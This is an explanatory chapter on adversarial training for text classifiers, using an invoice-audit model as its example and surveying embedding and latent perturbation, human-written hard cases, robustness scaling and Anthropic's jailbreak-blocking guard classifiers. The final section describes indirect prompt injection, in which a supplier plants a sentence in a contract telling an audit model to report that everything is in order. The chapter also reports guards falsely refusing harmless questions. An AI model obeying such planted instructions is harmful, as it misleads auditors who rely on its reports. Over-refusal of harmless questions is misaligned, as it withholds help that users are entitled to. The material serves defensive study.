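Suppose a simple model adds up a score for each word, subtracts 1.3, and flags an invoice if the result is above zero. "Urgent" scores 1.4, "consulting" 0.5 and "fee" 0.1, so an invoice for an "urgent consulting fee" gets 0.7 and is flagged. If the supplier writes "prompt" instead of "urgent", and "prompt" scores 0.2, the result falls to −0.5 and the invoice passes. The search finds this swap, and the developer adds the new wording to the training data with the label "check".

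For long documents, an attack can use the gradient to shortlist promising swaps, then run the model on each to see which works best. An attack with 50 steps that tries 100 swaps per step needs 50 backward passes and about 5,000 forward passes to alter one document. Ordinary training needs one of each per document. Because the attack takes so much more computation, it makes sense to store altered documents and use them more than once.

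### Perturbing the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoid the search by changing the embeddings instead of the words. If e stands for a document's embeddings and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to them, the loss on the altered document is

L(θ, e + ε × g / ‖g‖, y)

where ‖g‖ is the ℓ2 size of the gradient. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) also finds the change by treating the loss as a straight line near the embeddings. As with FGSM, this roughly doubles the cost of training.

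The weakness is that the distance between two words' embeddings does not reliably show whether a manipulator can replace one with the other. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and a word's score is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. "Urgent" is at (1, 1), and its synonym "prompt" is 1.26 away at (0.6, −0.2). Moving "urgent" by 0.5 in the worst direction takes it to (0.7, 0.6), which is not the embedding of any word. This lowers the invoice's total only to 0.2, so the model still flags it. But a model that resists every change of 0.5 to "urgent" can still miss the invoice when the supplier writes "prompt" instead.

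Miyato and colleagues mainly wanted more accurate classifiers. They reported the best results at the time on several tasks with few labelled examples, such as judging whether a review is positive. They also used a version that needs no labels because it looks for the change that most alters the model's output, much as TRADES does. These results suggest the method can improve accuracy on ordinary text, but they don't show that it protects a model against a supplier who rewords an invoice.

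### Perturbing an inner layer

Latent adversarial training applies the change deeper in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the model as two parts, f and g. The first part turns the text into internal values, or latents, and the second turns those into an answer. The objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

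with a limit on the size of δ. Each attack step has to run only the second part. If a model has 24 layers and the developer perturbs the output of the eighth, a step runs 16 layers, about two-thirds of the full cost.

The hope is that inner layers represent meaning more directly than words do, so that one change to the latents can stand in for many rewordings. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) found that the method can make image and language models more robust to failures for which the developer has no examples. They also found that techniques meant to improve robustness sometimes made models more vulnerable to new failures. A developer who uses latent training therefore still has to test the model on real rewordings.

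A targeted version of latent adversarial training pushes the latents towards a particular harmful behaviour. Targeting makes no difference for an audit model with only two answers, because raising the loss on a bad contract already pushes the model towards "don't check".

### Having people or models write hard cases

The third approach replaces the search with writers, who try to produce texts that the model gets wrong. If D is the original training data and H the collection of hard cases, the objective is an ordinary average:

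min over θ of the average over (x, y) in D and H of L(θ, x, y)

Human writers can reword a whole document, which a token search seldom does well, but the developer has no guarantee that their versions come close to the worst case. The main resource this method requires is the writers' time.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their classifier read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury to any character. They collected hard cases in three rounds:

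1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This gave 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This gave 4,904 examples.

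Each new classifier trained on 166,210 passages in total, because the researchers removed one original passage for every hard case they added. The comparison therefore isn't distorted by extra data. These are the average times contractors needed to find a passage that fooled the classifier:

| Classifier | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
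| After all three rounds | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

The training did not measurably worsen performance on ordinary passages. Each classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages, and the share of harmless passages rejected was 25.5 percent before training and 24.5 percent after. That many false alarms is manageable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but an auditor with a million documents would have to read about 250,000 harmless ones.

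The doubling is real but modest, since a fraudster with a large false invoice would willingly spend another 13 minutes on it. When Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifier themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, so the contractors' times probably overstate how hard it was to fool.

Labellers judged only 62 percent of the tool-assisted training examples to be injurious. Writing the injurious ones would have taken roughly 660 to 1,320 hours, at 13 to 26 minutes each. An audit firm would also need accountants or lawyers to decide whether a reworded clause is still bad.

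### Model size and the attacker's computation

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the search approach on text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. The tasks included detecting spam and judging film reviews. The main attack used the gradient to choose ten tokens to add to the end of each text. The design of two tasks guaranteed that this wouldn't change the right answer. For the other tasks, they checked a sample of the altered texts by hand to confirm that it hadn't.

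Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in the Pythia family almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Clean accuracy was at least 98 percent for every size, so it did not reveal this.

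In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues altered 200 new texts to fool the current model and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90 percent to under 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for every model size. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image experiments. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

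The protection depended on where the attack inserted tokens. Large models kept most of their resistance when the tokens came 90 percent of the way through the text, and small models kept less. No model resisted reliably when the tokens came at the beginning. A developer hardening a contract reader should alter text throughout the training documents, because a manipulator can target any clause.

Howe and colleagues also compared what each side has to spend. They held the attack's success rate at 2 percent and measured how much more computation the attacker needed as the defender did more adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the result is close to a straight line with slope s, which means that

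attacker's computation = constant × (defender's computation)^s

The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their spending. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much.

Larger models moved the whole line in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. That is an extrapolation, and it assumes that defenders can afford ever larger models. But the comparison leaves out an advantage for the defender, who trains the model once, while this attacker has to run a new search for each document. The ten added tokens would often look like nonsense to a person, but that doesn't help if the model passes the invoice and no person reads it.

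### Classifiers that guard language models

The most thoroughly tested text classifiers guard chatbots. They read users' questions and the chatbot's answers, and block dangerous material such as instructions for making chemical weapons. The main threat is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of such guards at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model then generated examples of each kind, and the researchers made more by translating and paraphrasing these examples and applying known jailbreaks to them. An audit firm could do something similar with written rules about invoices, since it is more likely to have those than thousands of known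 frauds.

The evidence comes from two versions of the classifiers, and neither had both a thorough human test and a low refusal rate. Participants in a bug bounty spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. An improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the chatbot. In an automated test, it blocked 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, while the chatbot's own training blocked 14 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

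Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the guards needed. They first replaced the separate classifiers for questions and answers with one that reads both together, since an answer may look harmless without its question. To save computation, they then had a smaller classifier screen everything and pass about 10 percent on to the larger one. The smaller classifier used a third as much computation, so an average conversation took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computation of a full reading by the larger one, and the screening accounted for about 77 percent of that.

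The final version screens with a linear probe, a weighted sum of values that the chatbot has already calculated while writing its answer, so screening adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system averages the two scores with nearly equal weights.

| System | Cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
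|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

One attack exposed a serious weakness by getting useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The saving in computation is large. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1 percent to the computation needed to run one of its larger chatbots.

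The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious weaknesses, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12 percent. This calculation assumes the attempts were independent, which they weren't. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

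Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073 percent for their own version of the previous generation, and from that baseline the drop is about 32 percent. The two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The 0.05 percent includes correct refusals, so the false-refusal rate should be somewhat lower.

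An audit model is unlikely to achieve such a low rate, because a false invoice may look much like a genuine one, whereas most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Refusals also rise when the developer draws the boundary more cautiously. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that the safeguards on Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026, were triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The system passed those questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off a false alarm.

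In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for biology, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 percent fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions in the company's own tests. It doesn't give the rate before or after, so how many harmless questions still trigger a switch is unknown.

### Which of these methods are adversarial training?

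In the strict sense, adversarial training uses examples made against the model's current state. Howe and colleagues do this with words, Miyato and colleagues with embeddings, and latent adversarial training with the network's internal activations. Ziegler and colleagues' method also qualifies because they kept passages that fooled a recent version of the classifier, although people did much of the searching for them.

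Anthropic's guard classifiers rely mainly on varied training examples. Translating or paraphrasing a forbidden question broadens the training data whether or not the new wording fools the classifier. Sharma and colleagues also had a language model write new attacks from descriptions of known ones. This would be adversarial training in the strict sense only if they aimed the attacks at the current classifier or kept those that fooled it. Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of synthetic data and list automated attacks as a future improvement. They tested on attempts from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training, which suggests that the training data included attempts from other red-teamers.

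Training on varied examples can evidently help a lot. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers blocked more attacks as they increased the amount of data, the number of ways of altering it and the size of the classifier. They had less success training a chatbot directly on attacks that had worked, because what it learned didn't reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code. Nobody in these studies compared the same guard trained on varied examples and trained in a strict attack loop, so it is unclear how much the loop would add.

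For an audit model, it makes sense to train on varied examples first, since they are easy to produce, and then attack the trained model. If similar failures keep appearing, the developer can add them to the training data and repeat the process. A language model can write the rewordings, but someone has to check that each false invoice is still false after rewording.

### When a document contains instructions

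An ordinary classifier returns a score, so a manipulated document can only change that score. An audit firm may instead give a contract to a general language model and ask it to list any unusual terms. The model receives the firm's request and the contract as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions in either. A supplier could add a sentence to the contract telling the model to report that everything is in order. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and Howe and colleagues note that it can affect users without their knowledge.

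The added sentence leaves the contract's terms unchanged, so this is an adversarial example in the usual sense. But it can do more damage than a reworded clause. The model might write a convincing explanation of why the contract is safe, which could mislead an auditor who reads only the summary. If the model is reading several documents together, an instruction in one could change what it reports about the others. If it can approve payments or send emails, the supplier may be able to trigger those actions. The instruction can also arrive indirectly, when another AI system copies it from a document into a report that the audit model reads.

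Adversarial training can include documents with planted instructions, as with the detector of malicious instructions described earlier. But if only the bad documents in the training data contain instructions, the model may learn to flag anything that sounds like an order. Contracts often contain sentences such as "Disregard the previous price list", so the developer also needs genuine documents with such language. The planted instructions should appear in different places, because when Howe and colleagues trained resistance to manipulation at the end of a text, it didn't carry over to manipulation at the beginning.

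Training can't guarantee that the model will ignore every such instruction, so the firm should also limit the harm the model could do by following one. It can block the model from making payments or sending anything, have it read each document separately, and accept only answers in a fixed format. A second classifier could read the contract and the model's report together, as Anthropic's newer guards do with questions and answers. It would have a better chance of noticing that the report leaves out an unusual clause, although instructions in the contract could manipulate it too.
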